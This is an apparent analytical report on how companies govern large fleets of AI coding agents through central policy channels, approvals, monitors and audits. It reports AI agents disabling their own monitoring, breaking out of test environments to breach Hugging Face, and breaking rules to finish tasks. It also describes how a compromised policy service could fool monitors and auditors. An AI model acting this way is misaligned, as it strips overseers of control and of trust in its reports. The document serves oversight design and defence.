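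People often approve bad requests even when they are paying attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants went through a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, some beyond its authority. Depending on the permission system, they approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were prompted to review. The approval rate was highest among people who had first written their own rules, but those rules also determined which actions triggered a prompt, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

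The dialog may help the company more by alerting it to an attack than by blocking one. Suppose 40% of the company's 5,000 users accept a malicious hook. It runs on 2,000 machines, which is a disaster, but Claude Code closes for the 3,000 users who refuse. About 830 clients fetch the change in the first ten minutes, so around 500 people could find that their agent has shut down in that time, and some of them will call the help desk.

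The approval dialog in Anthropic's Claude Code protects least in unattended runs, such as overnight jobs, which get the new settings without approval. If a terminal session can't show the dialog, or an error closes it before the user answers, Claude Code keeps the settings the user last approved.

Anthropic probably has a practical reason for the difference. The machine that runs the overnight job may never have had a person approve anything on it, and holding back the whole policy would also hold back its bans. A better compromise would apply the bans immediately and hold back programs and network addresses until a person has approved them somewhere.

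*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which a person must approve each risky action in real time and silence counts as rejection. Each approval works once and covers only the exact bytes that will run, so nobody can swap the command afterwards. An overnight job would stop at its first risky action, so the company would have to arrange for somebody to be awake or redesign the job.

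### A second administrator

Unlike users, another administrator can often judge whether a strange setting is legitimate. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for developers of advanced AI models, includes a control from the US standards agency NIST under which two authorised people must approve a privileged command. CISA gave similar advice after the attack on Stryker. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't always work together, and warns organisations to consider the risk of delay when safety requires an immediate response.

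That delay is a problem for the database ban. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a way around it, in which two named people must sign any change that loosens the rules, such as a higher spending limit. Either can tighten the rules alone, with immediate effect, and notify others afterwards. The one-person route covers only restrictions that the signed policy already provides for, so nobody can use it to send new text. The book presents a conceptual design with no test results, but the asymmetry matches the risks well, because a thief with one account could remove permissions but not add any.

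Goujon argues that refusing by default creates no new security risk, but a stoppage can also do serious harm. As with the emergency route around a staged rollout, one administrator acting alone should not be able to ban everything.

Somebody also has to decide which changes count as loosening the policy. AWS's analysis can do this automatically for permission rules written in plain Cedar. No such analysis exists for instructions written in English, so every change to them should need two people, as should any new program or network address.

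A second approver helps only if that person sees the real change. In February 2025 attackers compromised a developer's machine at the company that supplied wallet software to Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange. Several people had to approve each transfer. According to Syed and colleagues, the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the request they approved replaced the wallet's code. Their signatures were all valid, and the attackers stole more than $1.4 billion.

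European payment rules address a similar problem by tying a customer's authentication code to one amount and one payee, so changing either makes the code invalid. The equivalent for agent policies is to have the second administrator's own computer compare the old policy with the exact file the agents will receive.

The software that counts approvals is another weak point. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) discusses systems in which a rule engine checks each approver's signature and then signs the transaction with a single master key. Anyone who takes over the engine and its key can sign transactions without the approvers. An agent console that requires two approvals has the same weakness if its server can send out a policy without them.

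A simpler way around the approval rule is to use one stolen administrator account to appoint a second administrator or turn the rule off, if the system allows either. Changes to the list of approvers need at least as much protection as changes to the policy.

### Reading the changes

Companies can also treat policy like program code, keeping it in a repository and having colleagues review each change, as GitHub recommends for Copilot. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) supports this, arguing that a policy change affects all agents immediately. It also recommends recording which policy version was in force at each step an agent took. After an incident, staff could then tell whether the agent broke the rule or the rule permitted what it did.

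Reviewers see one change at a time, though, and rules act together. In the scheme that *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes, each policy *j* gives a step a score π_j between 0 and 1 for how likely the step is to be a violation, and the runtime combines the scores:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

If five policies each give an ordinary step a score of 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. A sixth policy that gives the same step 0.2 raises the total to about 0.53, so a runtime that stops anything above 0.5 will now block ordinary work. A reviewer who reads only the new policy will miss this because the policy looks harmless by itself, so the company also needs to replay normal tasks under the whole set.

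Version history also shows who made a change. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing groups of agents, accepts whatever an insider signs with a valid key and attributes it to that insider. This may deter an employee who expects to be caught, but it deters someone using a stolen account much less, because the record names the account's owner.

The record is useful only if the administrator can't rewrite it. Goujon therefore gives the key that signs policies and the key that seals the logs to different holders, since anyone with both could authorise an action and then erase the record of it.

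Publishing the policy, as xAI promised to do with Grok's system prompts, lets many more people review it, provided that agents use the published text. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), which concerns the integrity of shared data, recommends a public log that nobody can edit, so that anyone can detect a signer who vouches for contradictory things. Agent runtimes could refuse any policy whose fingerprint isn't in such a log. An intruder then couldn't show reviewers one policy and send the finance team another. The intruder could still publish a harmful rule openly, and agents might apply it before anyone had read it.

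Codex's public source code includes the default instructions for its automatic reviewer, but an organisation can supply its own through the remote policy, as a later entry in *cloud requirements* explains. Outsiders can't see those custom instructions by reading the code. Organisations have legitimate reasons to keep them private, since they may name internal servers and reveal what the rules don't cover. Showing them to all staff would be a reasonable compromise, because the people who use an agent every day have the best chance of noticing an odd instruction.

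### A compromised policy service

All of these measures rely on the service that stores and applies the policy to do so honestly. Few researchers have studied what happens when it doesn't. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 permission systems for agents and found that all but one assume both the agent and its provider are benign.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines this for SAGA, a research system that controls which agents may contact each other. Each user registers their agents with a central service called the Provider and writes a contact policy for each agent. When Bob's agent wants to contact Alice's, the Provider checks Alice's policy and, if it allows the contact, gives Bob's agent the address and a one-time key. The two agents use the key to create a pass that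 expires after a set time or number of requests. Bob's agent then has to go back to the Provider.

SAGA's designers proposed running the Provider as several copies so that it survives a crash. Laws and colleagues assumed that an attacker, perhaps an insider at a cloud company, controls some of those copies and makes them send false information. They carried out 16 attacks that caused six kinds of harm.

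| Harm | Example | Attacks | What repair can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a user out | Altering a new user's password before storing it | 2 | Possibly the lockout itself, since each person gets one account |
| Hiding who owns an agent | Skipping the identity check | 1 | Harm by agents that nobody can trace |
| Leaking private data | Copying email addresses and passwords | 2 | The leak |
| Blocking control of an agent | Discarding an order to revoke it and reporting success | 2 | Contacts made in the meantime |
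| Allowing forbidden contact | Handing over all of an agent's one-time keys at once | 4 | Damage to the agent's owner |
| Blocking permitted contact | Deleting an agent's one-time keys | 5 | Work that failed in the meantime |

The discarded revocation is the most worrying for a policy channel. An administrator would ban agents from the customer database and see a message that the ban had been saved, but the agents would keep reading its records.

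Laws and colleagues built four defences and measured what each cost.

| Defence | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full replication | Throughput falls to about 1% | Leaked data; attacks that control too many copies |
| Monitoring | Throughput falls to about 95% | Leaked data; false logs; harm before detection |
| Auditing | Throughput falls to about 85% | Leaked data; attacks that spare the auditors |
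| A hybrid of replication and monitoring | Average delay roughly doubles | Whatever the defence on each part misses |

Full replication makes the copies agree on every change even if some of them send false messages. Withstanding *f* such copies takes 3*f* + 1 copies in total, so four copies can withstand one. Because each copy exchanges messages with all the others, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of copies. In ordinary replication, it grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

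This doesn't fully explain a hundredfold drop. By that count, four copies need about 16 messages and the three ordinary copies need about three, which is about a fivefold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the blockchain database that the researchers used, and a faster one might do considerably better. However, they replicated only the database in their speed tests. A complete version would also replicate the software that makes the access decisions, which would slow it further.

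A 99% loss of capacity would also matter less for a policy channel than the figure suggests. In a simulated deployment across three continents, the Provider's part in setting up a contact took 2.45 seconds with full replication and 0.32 seconds without it, while the agents' models ran for between 8 and 34 seconds. A company changes its agents' rules perhaps a few times a day, so it could tolerate slow agreement on each change as long as the hourly checks by 5,000 agents used a faster route.

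Replication doesn't protect confidentiality, because every copy holds the data and any compromised copy can leak it. Its guarantee also fails if an attacker controls more than *f* copies.

Monitoring doesn't make anyone wait, because the Provider answers as usual and a separate program afterwards compares the requests that users sent with the changes that appeared in the database. This comparison reveals requests that were dropped and changes that nobody requested. The monitor also works out what the database should contain and checks each access decision against that. With a waiting time of 100 milliseconds, it detected every attack in the researchers' one-minute test after a short delay.

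The monitor depends on accurate records. Because the cloud operator runs it, it offers little protection against a dishonest operator. The test covered malicious access-control software but not a malicious database. The monitor also reacts only after a forbidden contact has happened, which may be too late if the attacker needs just one.

Users audit the Provider by sending requests whose correct outcome they already know. An auditor might revoke an agent and then try to contact it, or register two agents whose policies forbid contact and see whether the Provider connects them. Audit requests take up capacity like any others, and they made up a quarter of the traffic in the speed tests. A company that audited less would lose less throughput but find attacks later.

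If an auditor makes *m* checks every δ seconds, and the Provider cheats on each request with probability α, the expected time to detection is:

δ / (1 − (1 − α)^*m*)

This assumes that a check always detects cheating. With three effective checks every 15 seconds, detection takes about 23 seconds on average if the Provider cheats on 30% of requests, and more than eight minutes if it cheats on 1%.

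If the Provider can recognise the auditors, it can respond honestly to them and never be caught. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use ordinary accounts and software and vary their timing. But an attacker targeting a single victim doesn't need to recognise auditors. It could cheat only on requests about Alice's agent, which would leave every other user's audits clean, and only Alice could discover it.

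The hybrid divides users and agents among separate groups of servers, with full replication for the most sensitive agents and monitoring for the rest. With one fully replicated group in ten, the average delay was 0.63 seconds, about twice the original. Agents in the replicated group wait much longer than that average, about as long as before. Because the data is also divided, one compromised group exposes only about a tenth of it.

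None of the four defences would stop a harmful order from an authorised person. If a thief uses Alice's account to change her contact policy, the copies will all accept the change, the monitor will match it to a request, and the auditors will find the Provider working correctly.

The methods are still useful against a stolen administrator account if a monitor checks each policy that reaches the agents against the changes two people approved in the repository, and raises an alarm when it finds no match. That would catch a thief who skips the review by editing policies directly in the console. A few test agents that regularly attempt forbidden actions would reveal a ban that someone had quietly removed.

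### An insider among the signers

Nobody has a good defence against a trusted approver who turns against the company. Goujon lists nine threats to communication between agents and their tools. An insider who co-signs a malicious policy is one of the two against which none of the book's six main defences is strong. The software that enforces policies can't distinguish the malicious policy from a legitimate one. Goujon therefore relies on separating the key holders and requiring two people to sign, so the second person is the only obstacle.

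That obstacle is weaker against an insider than against an outsider. In the earlier example of threshold signing, any two of three keys can approve a policy, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen. An outsider has a 0.725% chance of getting enough keys. An insider already holds one and needs either of the other two, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The insider may not need to steal anything, because a busy colleague may well sign a long change with a harmless description.

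Choosing approvers from different departments and rotating them makes collusion between two people harder to arrange, but can't rule it out. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing groups of agents by separating powers, states that it doesn't guarantee protection against such collusion. If one adversary controls both of the roles that must approve a set of rules, the record will be procedurally correct, but the content can still be malicious. The remaining protection is a set of automatic checks on the content, which reject some harmful rules regardless of who signed them.

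Such limits are the most useful protection here because they don't depend on anyone being honest when approving a request. Syed and colleagues tested one in a small simulation of an exchange. Their program approved a withdrawal only if it matched the customer's signed instruction and fitted within a separate spending budget. When they compromised the source of the customers' instructions, malicious withdrawals went through, but the total stayed within the budget. Spending also stayed within a budget of 100 units in all 20 trials in which 64 requests arrived together. The data were synthetic, so the test confirms the logic but doesn't show how a real exchange would fare.

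The company with 5,000 agents could have its database server release no more than 100 customer records an hour to all agents combined, whatever the agents' policy allows. Two corrupt administrators could then sign any policy they liked and still get only 100 records in the first hour. They would get 2,400 in a day if nobody noticed, so the company would want a daily limit as well. Neither administrator should be able to change the limits, so the people who run the database have to control them through a system that the agents' policy channel can't reach.

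## Does central policy give people real oversight of their agents?

Central policy gives people only partial oversight of their agents at present. An administrator can change the rules for most of them within an hour, but some sessions never receive the new rules, and it is hard to tell which ones. Before the company with 5,000 agents can say that its ban on the customer database amounts to oversight, it has to meet four requirements:

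- The rule reaches every agent.
- The overseer can confirm which rule is in force.
- The agent can't change the rule.
- Someone accountable decides what the rule is and when to stop an agent.

These are minimum requirements, because an agent that receives a written rule still breaks it some of the time.

### Sessions that never receive the rule

Whether a Claude Code session fetches the company's policy depends on where it runs and how it signs in. The table is based on Anthropic's guides and assumes the company has also installed a policy on its own machines.

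| Session | Policy from the web console | Policy on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal on a laptop, with a company login | Yes | By default, mostly only if the console supplies none |
| Laptop set to reach the model through another cloud provider | No | Yes |
| Automated job that uses a separate organisation's key | No | Yes |
| Cloud session on Anthropic's servers | Yes | No |
| Cowork on the user's machine | No | Yes |
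| Cowork in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's servers | No | No |
| Claude Tag on Anthropic's servers | No | No |

Cowork, part of Claude's desktop app, runs its sessions on Claude Code. A company can require Cowork to work inside a full virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the agent from the rest of the laptop. This isolation also keeps the laptop's policy from reaching the agent, so a company that turns it on for safety loses its Claude Code rules in those sessions, except for limits on where users may get plug-ins, which Anthropic's servers apply. Claude Tag, a separate service, has its own administrator settings, so the company would have to restrict it there as well.

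A laptop that reaches the model through another cloud provider skips the policy fetch. The administrator can't correct this from the console, because the correction would have to arrive through the same fetch. A company that uses other providers on purpose can run its own policy gateway instead.

Managed settings also bind only Claude Code. A programmer who calls the same model from a different tool isn't under them.

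Suppose 200 of the 5,000 agents run in sessions that never fetch the policy. The ban doesn't reach them, and the console can't count them because they never contact it. But any agent that reads customer records has to connect to the database server, so staff could compare the server's connection log with a list of the agents known to have the ban and investigate any that aren't on the list.

### Confirming which rule is in force

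Anthropic's audit log records the policies saved on the server, and customers have to ask Anthropic for access to the log. The policy in force on a laptop can differ from the saved one. If Claude Code can't read any of the settings in a new policy, it normally applies none of them and keeps its stored copy, according to Anthropic. If an administrator deletes the remote policy, clients keep enforcing it until their next successful fetch.

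A user can check one machine by running a diagnostic command. It reports whether the policy loaded, the organisation has none, the fetch failed, or the client skipped the fetch, and gives the reason for a skip. Staff should also check the permissions in effect, because users can add to the lists of permitted actions unless the administrator has locked those lists.

Checking a few machines gives weak evidence about all of them. If 4% of agents lack the ban, an administrator who checks ten at random has about a one in three chance of finding at least one that lacks it (1 − 0.96^10). Checking 50 raises the chance to 87%. But if the uncovered agents all run on remote servers, checking laptops will not find them, however many are checked.

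A company might also want its own record of policy changes, separate from the vendor's. Claude Code's log on the user's machine omits changes that arrive from Anthropic's server or are made through device management. The program that keeps the log also can't block a policy change.

When Claude Code applies a risky setting without approval in an unattended run, it doesn't update its stored copy of the policy, so someone who examined the machine the next day might find no trace of the rules the agent had worked under.

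*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what information developers and deployers should keep and give investigators on request. That information should include the exact policy in force during each run. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly calls for companies that disclose an incident to include the implementation details that change how agents behave at runtime, and a remote policy update is one of those details.

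### Proof from the hardware

All of these checks depend on the machine's reports about itself being accurate. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses processor features to prove which software is running, even if an attacker controls the cloud company's servers.

Omega runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the cloud operator. Before an agent starts, trusted software computes fingerprints of its program, model and other components that shape its behaviour, and combines them into a single identity. A customer who wants proof sends Omega a fresh random number and gets back a report tied to that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The customer then compares the fingerprints with the expected ones.

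Omega also checks the agent's interactions with tools and other agents against a policy, and keeps a tamper-evident log. Each entry links an output to the agent's identity, its input, its context and the policy that applied. With such a log, the company could establish that a particular agent was under the database ban at 15:00, instead of inferring it from the time of the last fetch.

Giving every agent its own confidential machine would be slow because each machine takes about 18 seconds to start. Omega puts many agents into one machine and measures only the parts that change from agent to agent. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega performs as well as deployments that lack this protection.

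Omega assumes that a component behaves as expected once it has passed the check, and it doesn't defend against a component that an attacker takes over later. It also doesn't cover physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar traces, or attacks that stop the service. The design needs particular AMD processors and Nvidia chips in a data centre, so it wouldn't cover agents that run on laptops. Even a perfect record that an agent ran under version 42 of the policy doesn't show that anyone with authority had approved that version.

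### An agent that can reach its own controls

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. An agent with access to a control may therefore remove it without any hostile instruction, and a written rule against doing so would depend on the same agent judgment that failed in these incidents.

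Nadella argues for keeping controls out of the model's reach, citing a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. Companies can't trace a model's behavior to particular training data or internal settings the way engineers can trace ordinary software's behavior to a line of code. He therefore wants companies to treat every advanced model like a powerful employee, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. He also warns against relying on one opaque model to watch another.

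Claude Code's remote policy partly meets this standard. The original is on Anthropic's server, and a change to the copy on a laptop lasts only until the next successful fetch. A device policy is harder to change, but a programmer with administrator rights on the machine can edit it. An agent normally has the rights of whoever started it, so a company whose programmers have administrator rights should run their agents under a more limited account.

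GitHub keeps the Copilot policy in a repository, and a company may well let an agent tidy up all its repositories. If the agent can merge changes into the policy repository, it could loosen its own rules during a routine clean-up. The simplest precaution is to give no agent permission to merge there.

Microsoft is also trying to build respect for human control into its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft AI is holding a public consultation on its 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which should guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around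 the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

The second of these duties addresses a problem Lee and colleagues observed, which is that agents often broke a documented rule because they couldn't finish the task while following it. Training might make this rarer, but Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by. Nadella tells companies to assume that the model is compromised, so by his reasoning even a well-trained model would need outside controls.

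### A person who answers for the decision

Monitoring achieves nothing if nobody acts on its alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June.

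The company with 5,000 agents could repeat this mistake with a policy channel. If the database server sends an alert at two in the morning that agents are reading customer records, someone has to be on duty who knows that imposing the ban is their responsibility and has the authority to do it. Otherwise the ban won't go out until the office opens, however fast the channel is.

The European Union has written a version of this requirement into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button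 or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

None of this is binding yet. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. They usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent, but they would cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

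A remote policy channel could help a company comply with the Act, but it probably wouldn't be enough. The Act requires oversight that suits the risks but doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop. A ban that arrives at the next hourly check is slow for an agent that acts every few seconds. The Act also requires the system to stop in a safe state. If an agent has cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet booked the new one, a sudden ban on the booking tool leaves the patient with no appointment. The stop procedure should list unfinished actions for a person to complete or reverse.

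### Who should hold the channel

The vendor, the employer, the user and the regulator can each claim some right to decide what an agent may do.

Vendors already have considerable power over their customers' agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that watches for signs that an agent is acting against its user's intentions and can stop the agent. The system doesn't cover some types of request, and OpenAI doesn't offer a general way to resume a conversation that it has stopped. A vendor sees many customers' agents, so it may recognise a new kind of failure before any one customer does. It knows much less about whether a particular action was legitimate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring can flag legitimate activity.

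Governments can also act through the vendor. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, "hollowed out" firms* reports that the United States forced Anthropic to cut off worldwide access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If that account is right, companies in other countries lost the models their agents ran on because of a decision they had no part in.

Nadella favours the employer. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and says organisations should decide independently what a model can access and do. Microsoft sells the kind of management software this would require, so his advice calls for some caution. But his argument is sound for the customer database, because the employer is responsible for the records and knows where the copies are. The vendor does not know which server holds them or which staff need them.

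Users know the most about the task at hand and are often the only people who would notice an agent doing something odd, but they have little say over central policy. In Claude Code, they can refuse a risky policy change, but the program then closes. An employer can also use the policy channel to collect the full text of employees' conversations with an agent, so employees have a legitimate interest in what the policy contains.

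A regulator is badly placed to write individual rules, because it can't know that a backup of the database appeared last night. But it can require that a named person be able to stop the agent and that the company keep a record of what happened, as the AI Act will.

The employer seems like the right party to set rules about its own data and systems. The vendor needs a narrower power to stop agents when it finds a dangerous flaw, and it should promptly notify the customer when it does. Users should always be able to stop their own agent.

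### The case for central control

Central control's main advantage is speed. If the company had to email 5,000 people and 80% of them changed their settings that day, 1,000 agents could still read customer records that evening. A supporter of local control can reply that the company could shut off the agents' access at the database, without a channel to the agents. This would take effect at once and would also stop the 200 agents that never fetch a policy. This is a good reply if agents have their own logins, but shutting off logins they share with staff or the billing system would block those users and that system too.

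A single policy also treats every customer's data alike, whichever employee handles it, and an auditor can read one document instead of 5,000 sets of personal preferences. But one rule may not suit every job. Banning access to customer records protects customers from a coding agent that doesn't need those records, but it makes a customer-service agent useless. Separate rules for each group solve much of this problem, though they leave more rules to check.

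The most important safety argument is that someone must be able to stop an agent. Nadella compares this to an emergency brake, and says an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. The hourly policy channels described earlier are poorly suited to this, because an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 more actions on average, and up to 360, before its next check. When an administrator turns off Claude Code's Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device, connected sessions stay connected until their next policy refresh, which happens about once an hour.

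A vendor's automatic stop may also come too late. OpenAI warns that its monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the system finds a problem, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. The company advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

A gateway is a better way to stop an agent because it can refuse the agent's next call, but the user still needs a stop button for work on the laptop itself. An attacker who steals an administrator's account could also use the central control to stop agents.

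### The case for local control

Under local control, no single administrator has an account that an intruder could steal to command all 5,000 agents. The intruder would have to reach 5,000 machines or deceive 5,000 people. However, local settings have their own supply chain, which the Hades worm exploited, and a central block on unknown hooks would have protected people who had never heard of the worm.

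A programmer also has reason to object if somebody else can start a program on her work machine, or send her conversations to a new address, without her consent. The employer can answer that the machine and the data belong to the company. A stronger answer is that the customers whose records are at stake haven't consented, so the programmer's agreement can't settle whether her agent may read those records. Her consent is still a good test for changes that affect her own machine and privacy.

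Local control also lets an agent keep working when the central policy server fails, because its rules are on the laptop, and nobody can halt it by attacking that server. A central system can achieve nearly the same if its agents store copies of their policies, but they won't receive bans issued during the failure.

Neither arrangement helps if the model becomes unavailable, as The Stack reports happened to Anthropic's customers. Nadella's remedy is to avoid depending on any single model for an important outcome. The company with 5,000 agents would need a second vendor's agents ready, with the database ban already written into that vendor's settings and tested. Otherwise, when staff switch agents in an emergency, the ban won't apply to the new ones.
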